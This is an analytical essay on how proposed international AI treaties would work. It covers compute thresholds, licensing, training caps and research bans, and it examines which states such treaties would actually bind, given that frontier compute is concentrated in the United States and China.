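# AI treaty conditions that bind only frontier states, and what wide membership would show

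## Where frontier AI is developed and what a treaty could ask of its members

In an AI treaty, states would accept duties under international law about how governments and companies develop or use artificial intelligence. Many proposals focus on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Training such a model takes a very large number of specialised chips, and only a few companies, in very few states, can get enough of them.

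Suppose that 191 of the 193 members of the United Nations, all but the United States and China, join a treaty that caps very large training runs. Membership would be almost universal, but nearly all the companies able to exceed the cap are American or Chinese. Because a treaty creates no duties for states outside it, those companies could carry on as before. Most of the 191 members host no company that would have exceeded the cap, so they could join without changing anything they do.

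That does not make the treaty worthless, since some members may have given up something real and others may have something to give up later. But it raises the questions of which states such conditions bind and what a state's decision to join reveals about the treaty if the state gave up almost nothing to join. A long list of members would not by itself show whether the treaty changes what states do (constraining) or only attracts states that were already willing to comply (screening).

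Lawyers call any treaty duty binding on the states that join. For the first question, though, a duty is binding only if it requires a state to depart from its baseline, which is what the state and its companies would have done without the treaty. A landlocked state with no fishing fleet can make a legally binding promise to limit its catch at sea, but the promise is non-binding in effect because the state would not have fished there anyway.

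### Thresholds, licences and limits

Training a model means adjusting its internal numbers, called parameters, using a huge number of examples. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). For language models, a common rule of thumb is to multiply the number of parameters by the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data, and then by six. Processing each token takes roughly two operations per parameter, and working out the corrections takes roughly four. Meta trained its 2024 model Llama 3.1, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

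A compute threshold is an amount of training compute, or a size of chip cluster, above which a rule applies. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, a threshold that Llama 3.1 exceeds. A US Commerce Department rule from November 2026 uses a hardware threshold. It requires data-centre companies abroad to get a licence before they rent Chinese firms more computing power than about 750 Nvidia H100 chips provide, according to 정 (2026), in *中 AI 연산력 46% 엔비디아 칩 의존"...통제 시 큰 타격 예상*, a Korean news report.

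The H100 has become the standard measure for such purposes. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, converts other chips into H100-equivalents in its *AI Chip Owners* dataset by comparing their peak 8-bit operations per second. One Google TPUv7 counts as about 2.3 H100s.

The larger a cluster is, the sooner it can reach a training-compute threshold. If we reasonably assume that each H100 sustains about 4 × 10^14 operations per second during training, 750 of them need a little over a year to reach 10^25 FLOP, while 100,000 need about three days. A limit on cluster size therefore applies to capacity before anyone has used it, while a limit on training compute applies to a single run, however long it takes.

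Inspectors can also count chips, at least in principle, whereas training compute often has to be inferred. The *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose parameter counts, dataset sizes or training times for several of their most resource-intensive models. Epoch AI then estimates compute from the hardware and how long it ran, or from the model's design and data. Where neither is known, it compares the model's test scores with those of models whose compute it knows. A treaty agency without access to the companies' records would have to guess in much the same way.

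A threshold sets only where a rule begins to apply. The rule itself might be a licensing duty, which requires a state to prohibit developers from training or releasing certain models without official permission. For example, a member might have to pass a law requiring any company that plans a training run above 10^25 FLOP to submit a safety plan to a national regulator and wait for a permit.

A development limit goes further and bans training runs or research beyond a stated point. The cap in the imagined treaty is a development limit because no permit would make a larger run lawful. Development limits need not mention compute. The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing AI that far surpasses people until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. The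 statement isn't binding, but states could write the same limit into a treaty. Draft treaties differ a good deal in which of these conditions they use and what numbers they set.

### How a state becomes a member

A state usually joins a treaty by one of two routes. In the first, its government signs the agreed text and later ratifies it. Signing mostly expresses an intention. Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which sets out the general rules, a state that has signed but not ratified has to do little more than refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose. Ratification is the formal act by which the state consents to be bound, and the government often needs approval at home first. An American president, for instance, can ratify a treaty in the constitutional sense only after two-thirds of the senators present have voted for it.

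The second route is accession, in which a state that did not sign the treaty, often because the signing period had closed, consents to be bound in a single step. It then has the same duties as a state that signed and ratified. The treaty usually sets how many states must ratify or accede before it enters into force.

Accession conditions are what a state must accept or do to join a treaty or agency. A state might only have to accept the text, or it might also have to pass a licensing law, declare large data centres to an inspectorate or pay a share of the budget.

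The list of signatories can therefore be much longer than the list of members. Political declarations, the usual product of AI summits, have signatories but no members in this sense. States do not ratify them, and they create no legal duties.

### How concentrated frontier AI is

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimated in October 2026 that 72% of the AI compute acquired since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself, which leaves about 18% for everyone else. The estimate rests largely on customs records. The news report *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026) explains that this method works because nearly all advanced AI chips pass through Taiwan for packaging. It also cites Epoch AI's findings that the American share of new compute rose to 78% in the first half of 2026, and that China has about 18% of the world's AI chips by number,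 almost twice its share of compute, because it relies more on weaker chips.

The Chinese figure is the less certain of the two. In April 2026 Epoch AI estimated that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000, or roughly a third of the country's compute. An older Epoch AI count of large chip clusters by location, from May 2025, put China at 15% and the United States at about three-quarters. Even allowing for this uncertainty, the imagined treaty's 191 members would together have roughly a sixth of the world's AI compute.

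Much of that compute serves users rather than training frontier models, so the members' share of frontier training is probably smaller still. *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated*, a chart by the commentator Poleg of Epoch AI's data from August 2026, shows that the United States and China account for nearly all of the estimated compute used to train frontier models.

Counts of models show a similar pattern but are noisier. For 2025, Stanford HAI lists 50 notable models from the United States, 30 from China, 5 from South Korea, and one each from Canada, France, Hong Kong and the United Kingdom. "Notable" is a looser standard than "frontier", because Epoch AI's staff pick the models by hand and accept historical significance or high citation rates as well as state-of-the-art results. A model counts for a country if at least one author works at an institution there. Four of the 2025 models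 came from the research arm of the Korean company LG, but this does not show that South Korea hosts a developer near the frontier.

China's place at the frontier is easier to defend, though its developers trail. In *America and China*, a November 2026 article in the Hoover Institution's Freedom Frequency, Dan Wang estimates that American laboratories lead by six to nine months and that the United States has roughly seven times as much compute. The gap between individual sites can be larger. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier (2026) estimates that Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, which SpaceX runs in Tennessee. Still, a cap set slightly above today's best models would constrain developers less than a year behind soon after it constrained the leaders.

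### Developer, chips and owner

The national shares of compute show where chips are located, but not who owns them or who trains models on them. A treaty could base its duties on any of the three.

Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. That is close to the 72% located in the United States, but mostly by coincidence, since American cloud companies often build abroad and other firms own chips on American soil. The best-known developers own very little compute. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and the cloud company CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Amazon and Google.

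A developer and the chips it uses can also be in different countries. In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, said that the Chinese company Moonshot had trained its AI on a cluster of Nvidia chips in Thailand. *中国公司使用东南亚算力风险正在抬升*, a report in the Chinese business magazine 财经, treats it as common for companies to train abroad, where the good chips are, and serve users from data centres at home. At the time this was mostly legal, because American export rules covered the shipment of chips but not their rental. In August a US agency began to map the practice (Stanciuc, 2026, *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips*), and the November licence rule followed. 정 cites one think tank's estimate that Chinese AI companies get about 24% of their compute from data centres abroad.

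If Thailand had joined the treaty and China had not, Thailand's duty over the alleged Thai run would depend on what the treaty required members to control. If members had to control the developers based in their territory, Thailand would have no duty to act, because Moonshot is Chinese. If they had to control the data centres in their territory, Thailand would have to stop the run. If the duty followed ownership of the chips, it would fall on the home state of the company that owns the cluster, which may be neither country. In the case of the 191 members, a treaty covering developers would therefore reach almost no frontier training, while one covering data centres would reach the roughly one-sixth of AI compute located in members' territory, including what American and Chinese companies rent there.

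### Four groups of states

It helps to sort states by what they contribute to frontier AI. Some fit more than one group, and the simplest convention is to place each in the first that fits.

A frontier state hosts at least one developer that can train models at or near the most capable level. The United States and China clearly qualify. The United Kingdom is harder to classify. Google DeepMind has its head office in London, but its parent company is American and presumably supplies most of its compute, and Stanford HAI lists DeepMind's models under Google. Treating the United Kingdom as a non-frontier state is defensible, but it would be a frontier state under a treaty that based duties on where researchers work.

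The states in the chip supply chain come next. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, fabricates virtually every leading AI chip. The South Korean firms SK Hynix and Samsung are two of the three leading makers of the high-bandwidth memory that the chips need. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. WireScreen's *GPU & AI Compute Intelligence*, a data vendor's briefing, includes this in its list of bottlenecks. Taiwan is not a member of the United Nations, so a treaty open only to UN members would leave out the place where nearly all these chips are made, even if all 193 members joined.

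States that host large data centres are harder to identify, because the number of data centres in a country doesn't show how large they are. Stanford HAI counts 529 in Germany, 449 in China and 314 in Australia. Yet *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment paper (Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, 2026), found no major publicly known concentration of AI chips operating in Australia, Italy or South Korea. Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres together appeared to hold less computing power than a single site in Indiana that Amazon built for Anthropic.

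Electrical capacity is a better guide than the number of buildings, but it includes ordinary data centres too. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) puts the United States at 56 gigawatts and China at over 24, with about 15 for the rest of Asia and the Pacific and 14 for Europe, the Middle East and Africa combined. China looks far closer to the United States on this measure than it does in AI compute.

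The clearest members of the hosting group are places that have courted AI companies. In the Malaysian state of Johor, contracted data-centre capacity grew from under 0.4 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to more than 2.3 gigawatts, according to figures quoted in 财经. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy's financial model ranks the United Arab Emirates alongside the United States as the most profitable places for data centres, mainly because large projects there start running soonest. States can enter this group within a few years, so a list drawn up when a treaty opens for signature will quickly go out of date.

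All other states mainly use AI. They buy access to models that foreign companies trained, or run freely downloadable ones on modest hardware. They have no developer near any plausible cap and no computing cluster that could handle a training run above it. Most of the 191 members in the imagined treaty are in this group.

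## Which states thresholds, licences and development limits would bind

The imagined treaty binds almost none of its 191 members because it limits only very large training runs. A lower cap would bind more of them, and a treaty might also include rules on chip clusters or research that bind states with no large developer. The claim that an AI treaty would bind only a few states therefore needs to be checked separately for each condition.

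### The numbers in four drafts

Several groups published proposals with specific limits in 2025. The strictest comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American research group that expects superintelligence built with anything like current methods to end in catastrophe. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a halt, led by the United States and China, that would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, while smaller runs would need neither.

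The other three proposals are *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* by Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human* by Anthony Aguirre. The table below follows *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), which sets out the thresholds of all four side by side.

| Draft | Bans training above | Licenses or monitors training from | Bans processing speeds above | Licenses or monitors hardware from |
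|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP (10^23 for post-training) | 10^22 FLOP | no figure | 16 H100-equivalents |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | no figure | no figure | no figure |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^19 FLOP per second | 10^17 FLOP per second |
| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^20 FLOP per second | 10^18 FLOP per second |

Post-training is further training that adapts an existing model. The caps above which ordinary training would be banned differ by a factor of a thousand. Llama 3.1, which took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train, would have been illegal under the two lower caps, and Meta would have needed a licence for it under the two higher ones.

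Scher and colleagues choose a low threshold because nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous model, and they think setting the limit too high would be far worse than setting it too low. Their ban would start just below the training compute of some widely used 2025 models, such as DeepSeek-R1 (about 4 × 10^24 FLOP) and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B (about 5 × 10^24 FLOP). They would also let members change the thresholds after the agreement takes effect, so a state could later be bound by a different threshold from the one in force when it joined.

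An H100 chip performs at most about 10^15 16-bit operations per second, so Miotti and colleagues' two processing speeds correspond to roughly 100 and 10,000 H100s, and Aguirre's to 1,000 and 100,000. Counting 8-bit operations instead would halve all four chip counts, so a treaty would have to specify which precision applies.

A speed limit can also make a training limit redundant. Suppose the ban on speeds above 10^19 operations per second applies to a single cluster. If each H100 sustains 4 × 10^14 operations per second, the largest legal cluster would need about eight years to reach 10^27 FLOP, and a one-year run would use slightly more than 10^26. Miotti and colleagues' training cap would therefore be closer to 10^26 than to 10^27 in practice. Aguirre's speed limit, read the same way, would allow a cluster that reaches 10^27 in under ten months, so the training cap would still matter under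 that proposal.

### Who has crossed each line

Past training runs give a rough idea of which states would have broken a condition without the treaty, though nobody can observe this directly. Epoch AI's data allow a count at three levels.

| Training compute | States whose developers had exceeded it | Date of the data |
|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP | United States | mid-2025 |
| 10^25 FLOP | United States, China, France, Saudi Arabia | mid-2025 |
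| 10^23 FLOP | 16 to 21 states | September 2025 to January 2026 |

Epoch AI identified 33 publicly disclosed models that meet a training compute threshold of 10^25 FLOP. All but three came from American or Chinese companies, if Google DeepMind counts as American. Counting its Gemini models as British, because its head office is in London, would add the United Kingdom as a fifth state.

The three exceptions, two models from the French company Mistral and one from the oil company Saudi Aramco, are less certain to be above the line than the rest. The estimates for Aramco's model and Mistral Large are both 1.1 × 10^25, only a tenth above the line, and Epoch AI labels them low-precision. The estimate for Mistral Large 2 is twice the line, but it relies partly on test scores, and estimates from test scores alone miss the true figure by a factor of 2.2 on average. Some models above the line may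 also have been missed, because Epoch AI thinks another 22 are probably below it but cannot rule them out.

The list is short for reasons other than cost. Anthropic has indicated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Epoch AI puts at 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP, cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. Governments and large companies in dozens of countries could afford that if they could get the chips and staff. A ban at 10^25 FLOP would therefore also bind any state where someone would have made such a run later, and a list of past runs cannot show how many such states there are. At the same price per operation, a run of 10^27 FLOP would cost around a billion dollars, which far fewer could afford.

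Only two models on the list exceed 10^26 FLOP, and both come from American companies. xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, is listed at 4.6 × 10^26, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 at 1.5 × 10^26, a figure that Epoch AI calls speculative. The largest Chinese model with an estimate, GLM-4-Plus, is listed at 3.6 × 10^25. In mid-2025, a cap at 10^26 would have affected training in the United States immediately, while Chinese developers could have nearly tripled their largest known run before reaching it. For a while, joining would have restricted China almost as little as a state with no developers.

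A fixed compute threshold covers more models every year. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The 2027 projection ranged from about 10 models if investment stalled to about 80 if it boomed. Many of these models could come from the same few companies. Still, regulators would have to handle far more cases or raise the threshold, and raising it would keep the number of bound states small.

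By contrast, institutions in many countries have paid for a training run of 10^23 FLOP, which costs hundreds of thousands of dollars or more. The January 2026 version of Our World in Data's *Cumulative number of large-scale AI systems by country* (2025), which uses Epoch AI's data, lists 17 places. Counting Hong Kong with China leaves 16 states, among them Australia, Finland, Israel, Japan, Russia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. The September 2025 version also includes Belgium, Brazil, India, Ireland and the Netherlands, which makes 21. A cumulative list should not shrink, so presumably somebody reclassified a few models.

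According to Epoch AI, American developers still account for over half of the known models above 10^23 FLOP, and Chinese developers for a quarter. Developers in the European Union made 45 such models, and those in the United Kingdom made 42. A rule at 10^23 FLOP would bind Finland, but far less often than it would bind the United States.

None of the drafts bans ordinary training at 10^23. Scher and colleagues' ban at 10^24 falls between two rows of the table, so past runs suggest that it would bind at least four states and perhaps as many as 21. Their approval rule starts at 10^22, where a run costs perhaps tens of thousands of dollars. It would cover every state in the bottom row and an unknown number of others. On these figures, the claim that only a few states would be bound holds for limits at 10^25 and above but not for limits at 10^23 and below.

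### Sixteen chips

Rules on hardware can bind even more states. Scher and colleagues would prohibit anyone from keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s fill two standard servers and cost about $500,000 in 2025.

At the sustained speed assumed above, those 16 chips would need about 18 days to reach 10^22 FLOP, the level at which the draft starts to require approval, and about five years to reach the outright ban at 10^24. The rule is thus much stricter than the ban alone would require. It is meant to show where nearly all the chips are, because an owner could otherwise combine several small clusters in different places for a larger run.

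Research universities, banks, car makers and well-funded start-ups in a great many countries could afford half a million dollars. A developer with only 16 H100s would need six months for a run of 10^23 FLOP, and most developers would not wait that long, so nearly all of the 16 to 21 states in the bottom row must have had larger clusters available. That gives a minimum number of states with such clusters. The real number is probably much higher, because most organisations that own them have never trained a model of that size and use the chips for research computing, or to run and adapt models that others have made.

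Almost all of these owners would have to move their machines to a facility covered by the treaty's inspectors, bring inspectors in or keep fewer chips. The exceptions would be owners whose machines were already in such a facility. The duty would apply to many owners but require fairly little of each, since they could go on using the chips for permitted work.

A hardware rule with a higher threshold would work much like a high training cap. The United States and China together account for about 90% of the computing power that *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) tracks, so a treaty covering only clusters of 100,000 H100s would have very little to regulate anywhere else. Miotti and colleagues' draft starts at roughly 100 chips and Aguirre's at roughly 1,000. These intermediate thresholds would cover universities and companies in a fair number of non-frontier states.

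### Licences without applicants

A licensing requirement changes little in a state where no developer trains models above the threshold. The state has to pass the law and set up an office to issue licences, but the office receives no applications.

In frontier states, the effect of licensing depends on how the office treats applicants. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes how a licensing system could grow in stages. Companies would first notify the government of a planned training run. Later they would have to submit a safety case, a structured argument that the run is acceptably safe, as operators of nuclear power plants do. Eventually they might have to wait for approval, as regulators already require for rocket launches and certain dangerous biological experiments. Releasing the finished model could require a separate permit, issued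 after independent testers had examined it.

Belfield expects rules of this kind to concern only the 5 to 10 biggest companies, each of which does a frontier training run once or twice a year. This expectation depends on governments raising the threshold as models grow, and on frontier training staying extremely expensive. Belfield accepts that better algorithms, or methods that spread a run over many sites, would weaken the case.

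The burden on those companies might be slight. They already assess risks before an expensive training run, and Belfield argues that sharing the assessment with a government would add little. Most member states would have no applicants, and if regulators in the rest approved every application, the licensing duty would be a formality there. It would constrain frontier developers only if regulators sometimes refused, or if companies changed their plans because they expected a refusal. A treaty that requires licences without saying what an applicant must prove lets each frontier state set that standard.

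The reach of a licensing rule also depends on whether it applies to training or to release. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese technology report, describes three Anthropic models from August, September and November 2026 that the company had not released. The November model scored well above Anthropic's best public one. A duty to license releases would not have covered any of the three while they stayed inside the company, but a duty to license training could have. Epoch AI's counts also miss such models, because they include only those that developers have made public.

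Some licensing rules reach beyond the states with large developers. Koopmanschap and Barten note that Miotti and colleagues would require a licence for modifications that make an existing model more capable, with no minimum amount of compute. Anyone who downloads an open model and improves it could therefore need a licence. Universities and small companies commonly do this, in far more states than those where a model has been trained at 10^25 FLOP. How much the rule would bind depends on what counts as an increase in capability.

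### Bans on research

A research ban needs no threshold. Scher and colleagues include a ban because developers can make models more capable by improving algorithms as well as by using more compute, so a cap on compute alone would gradually lose its effect. Their ban covers research towards more capable general-purpose models and research that would make the agreement harder to verify. Narrow applications such as self-driving cars would remain legal.

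Enforcement would focus on the people with the skills to contribute to this research, who number only in the thousands or tens of thousands by the draft's estimate. Governments would interview them, protect whistleblowers and gather intelligence. Inspectors would also check that permitted medium-scale training runs used only approved methods, because an unfamiliar algorithm would be a sign that someone had continued the banned research.

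Such a ban binds any state where a capable researcher would otherwise have worked on a forbidden topic. The 16 to 21 states with models above 10^23 FLOP are again a minimum. Researchers can test many ideas about architectures and training methods on small models, so a university can contribute without appearing in Epoch AI's data. But tens of thousands of researchers, spread unevenly over the world, would leave many states with hardly any. The ban would bind many more states than a cap at 10^25 FLOP, though probably not most states.

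A ban could also start to bind a member quickly, because a research group can move in months, whereas a data centre takes years to build. If the United States and China enforced the ban strictly, some of their researchers might look for a country with looser enforcement. A member that had nobody to restrain when it joined could then have a prominent laboratory to close.

### Thresholds that miss the frontier

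A high compute threshold can fail to bind even the frontier states. In early December 2026, Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, disclosed on social media that most of the Claude models released that year had each taken less than 10^26 FLOP to train. According to 机器之心, some of these models had advanced the frontier, and many had taken far less than 10^26 FLOP.

Most of those models used less than a tenth of the compute that a 10^27 FLOP cap would have allowed. Anthropic could have continued almost as planned, even though its home state had accepted a limit that sounds severe. The licensing thresholds at 10^25 FLOP might have applied to some of the models, depending on how far below 10^26 they were.

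The same 10^27 FLOP cap would have constrained some American companies more than others. Training Grok-3 had already taken nearly half that much compute by early 2025, so xAI would have had little room for a larger successor. Whether the cap binds the United States therefore depends on the company, and on how each company divides its compute between one large run and many smaller ones.

McCandlish also said that people often overestimate the compute behind Anthropic's models, which gives some reason to doubt Epoch AI's speculative figure for Claude Opus 4. If that figure is too high by half, Grok-3 was the only known model above 10^26 in mid-2025. The projection of 30 such models by the start of 2027 may also be too high, though other developers may have relied more on large runs than Anthropic did.

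### Limiting capability instead of compute

A treaty could avoid this problem by limiting what models can do, or a measure closely related to it, however little compute they need. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, suggested such a measure in November 2026. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that developers should compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen before.

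At each point in a text, a language model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Log-perplexity is the average negative logarithm of the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually followed. For a text of N tokens, this is −(1/N) Σ log p(token), where p is the token's probability given everything before it. A lower number means better prediction. With natural logarithms, a value of 0.69 corresponds to the uncertainty of choosing between two equally likely tokens.

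Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities once models reach a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70, but does not claim to know what they will be. Under his proposal, developers would agree on common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements. They would not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a specific milestone, such as a successor to the current practice of reading a model's written reasoning. OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman took up the idea eight days later. They want laboratories to agree on limits, with safeguards in place before each step up (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

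Unlike a compute threshold, a limit on log-perplexity would catch an efficient developer, but log-perplexity can fall quickly. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted a line to OpenAI's published figures for 13 models. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. At the earlier rate, OpenAI's models would have taken about eleven months to pass from 0.70 to 0.68. At the later rate they would take about seven weeks, which would be too short for governments that needed a year to agree on the next limit.

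Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's own figures, but raised three objections to using the measure as a limit. First, the measure misses much of what makes models capable, because it describes a model after pretraining, the stage in which it learns to predict text. Reinforcement learning comes afterwards and teaches the model to solve scientific problems, write code and act as an assistant, so two models with the same perplexity could differ greatly in what they can do. Kaplan also thinks that developers could easily game the measure, and that a limit on it would push them to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which it does not cover.

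Companies' models are also hard to compare. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models divide text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Shorter pieces are easier to predict, so Anthropic's models have a lower perplexity per token and look closer to any limit than they are. Measuring perplexity per character would largely solve this. Choosing a test text is harder. OpenAI used code from its own codebase, which rivals cannot see, while any public text could end up in a model's training data and make its score misleadingly good. A treaty would probably need an inspectorate that kept a secret test and ran it on every large model.

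A limit set just beyond the best current models would bind almost no states except those that host the leading developers. It would be even more selective than a cap at 10^25 FLOP, because Mistral and Aramco have reached that amount of compute without reaching the frontier. If the leading companies had already agreed on the same limit, a treaty would at first change little even for the United States, but it would keep the companies to the agreement when one of them wanted to leave.

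### Laws already in force

A state's baseline also includes what companies already do because of domestic law. Under the EU's AI Act, developers of models above its 10^25 FLOP threshold generally have to evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and secure the models against theft. These duties also apply to American companies that offer their models in the EU. A treaty that required testing and incident reports above the same threshold would therefore add almost nothing for the EU's 27 members. It would also add less in the United States than a comparison with American law alone would suggest.

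In the United States, President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP, and in 2024 Belfield treated that figure as an emerging standard. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. In September 2025, California passed a law that uses the same threshold and requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents. According to McCandlish, most of Anthropic's 2026 models would fall below that threshold.

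These laws require transparency and risk management, but they do not cap training or make developers get permission before starting a run. They already require much of what a treaty on reporting would, but very little of what a licensing duty or a ban would.

The revoked order also shows why a treaty that only repeats domestic law can still be useful. Such a duty does not bind a state in practice on the day it joins. It would start to bind if a later government wanted to repeal the law, because the state would then have to keep the rule, break the treaty or formally withdraw.

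### What a binding limit would cost a frontier state

A limit low enough to constrain the leading developers would require large sacrifices from their home states. Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement would mean giving up beneficial AI capabilities, imposing costs on industry and financial markets, ceding the American technological lead and risking leaks of sensitive information through inspections.

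Companies would lose revenue gradually, because the draft treaty would let them keep selling access to existing models but not train replacements at the same scale. A ban at 10^24 FLOP would prohibit even a new model the size of DeepSeek-R1. Competitors would catch up to the legal maximum and push prices down, and investors who had paid for better models would not get them. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* projects that the leading AI supercomputer of 2030 would cost $200 billion in hardware if trends continued. Owners could use many of their chips to run existing models, so they would lose only part of what they had spent.

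Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. A joint cap would have much the same effect on the US technological lead, because the leaders would stop at the cap and the followers would reach it later. The United States would give up its lead in training, while China would give up the chance to overtake but gain near parity. The United States would keep the real advantage of a larger stock of chips for running models, but it would probably still give up more than China.

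Military planners would see a further loss. If better models help with cyber operations, intelligence work or weapons design, a state that stops at a cap gives up advantages it cannot measure in advance. It must also trust that its rival has stopped. Scher and colleagues expect the United States and China each to assume that the other is hiding chips. They also warn that third countries might catch up. Without global enforcement, they think, a pause by the two powers would hold only until the next closest developer caught up, likely in a couple of years.

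Whether these sacrifices are worth making depends mainly on how dangerous a government believes further development to be. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify them. A government that puts the chance far lower, or thinks its own companies can manage the danger, would see a large and certain sacrifice for an uncertain benefit. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that neither the US nor the Chinese government was worried enough in mid-2025 to agree to a halt.

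Inspection is a further burden because it reveals things that rivals want to know. Under the draft, inspectors would initially have continuous physical access to the chips. They would also examine the methods used in permitted training runs, and governments would interview researchers. A rival's experts could learn where the data centres are, how much capacity they have and which techniques work. Developers can be wary of disclosing far less than inspectors would see. Pachocki writes that publishing OpenAI's perplexity figures gave competitors a clearer picture of where the company stood, and that the decision took some thought.

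Better technology could reduce this exposure. Scher and colleagues want members to develop tamper-resistant mechanisms on chips that could show whether a chip is training a model or only running one, so inspectors would need to visit less often. Until such mechanisms work, a frontier state must either show its rival more than it would like or accept less assurance that the rival is keeping to the limit.

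## What non-frontier states would still pay, now and later

A state without a frontier developer avoids most of these sacrifices, and may avoid all of them for now if the treaty only sets a cap, like the imagined one. Longer drafts would burden it more because they also regulate how companies make, ship and house AI chips, and many non-frontier states earn money from those activities. Any draft may also eventually limit models that nobody in the state can train yet.

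A state's loss from joining is the difference between its position inside the treaty and its position outside. If a cap slows the frontier, people in Kenya will wait longer for better models whether or not Kenya joins, so that delay, though a large loss, is not a loss from joining. It may be a reason for Kenya to oppose the treaty, but it is no reason to stay out once the treaty exists.

### Makers of chips and of chip-making machines

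Scher and colleagues would impose heavy duties on the chip supply chain from the start. Inspectors would follow every AI chip from fabrication through testing, packaging and assembly until it sat in a declared data centre, and they would also monitor the production of high-bandwidth memory. A factory where they could not do this would have to stop making AI chips until they could. TSMC, SK Hynix and Samsung would have to let inspectors watch production lines they guard closely.

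Members could sell finished chips to one another with a presumption of approval, but each sale of chip-making machines would need the consent of every state on the treaty's Executive Council, which at first means the United States and China. The rule would cover machines for lithography, deposition, etching, testing and packaging, so it would bind Japan, the home of Tokyo Electron, as well as the Netherlands.

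The Dutch and Japanese governments already restrict sales of advanced equipment to China under American pressure, so an American veto over those sales would change little. But a Chinese veto over a Dutch sale to a Samsung factory in South Korea would be new. The council would judge the risk of the buyer's country diverting the machine or leaving the treaty, and China would have a commercial motive to find such a risk.

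Taiwan would probably face the same monitoring without becoming a member. Scher and colleagues point out that the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects Taiwan's nuclear facilities under a three-way agreement with Taiwan and the United States, although Taiwan does not belong to the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

Losing customers outside the treaty could cost far more. Scher and colleagues' draft would deny AI chips and the means of making them to states that do not join. If the imagined treaty had such a rule, South Korean and Dutch companies would have to cut off customers in the United States, where most of the world's AI compute is. If the United States and China both joined, as the draft intends, the rule would cost suppliers little because few large buyers would remain outside. Belfield proposes a Secure Chips Agreement that would let a state import advanced chips only if an international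 agency had certified its regulation of frontier AI.

Finke's *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) uses a much more limited example, in which NATO's members and China agree on a cap on training compute and on how to relax it. Chip makers would have no separate duties under this agreement.

A cap could also reduce demand for chips. Epoch AI's 2025 projections imply that training notable models takes about 1 gigawatt of power in 2026, against roughly 11 gigawatts of AI data-centre capacity in 2024. By 2030, training would take around 50 gigawatts out of perhaps 100. A low cap might therefore affect a small part of the chip market at first and up to half by 2030, though less if companies switched some capacity to running models. But most buyers are American or Chinese. If their governments accepted the cap, suppliers would lose these sales whether or not South Korea and the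 Netherlands had joined.

### Data-centre hosts

Hosts would have to file paperwork and grant access, and they would lose customers. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, a member would have 120 days to send the treaty's technical body a register of every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, listing the chips' location, type, quantity and, where available, serial numbers. It would have to update the register at least every 90 days. Moving AI chips, even within the country, would require 14 days' notice and the body's approval. A broken chip would count as a working one until the body had certified its destruction.

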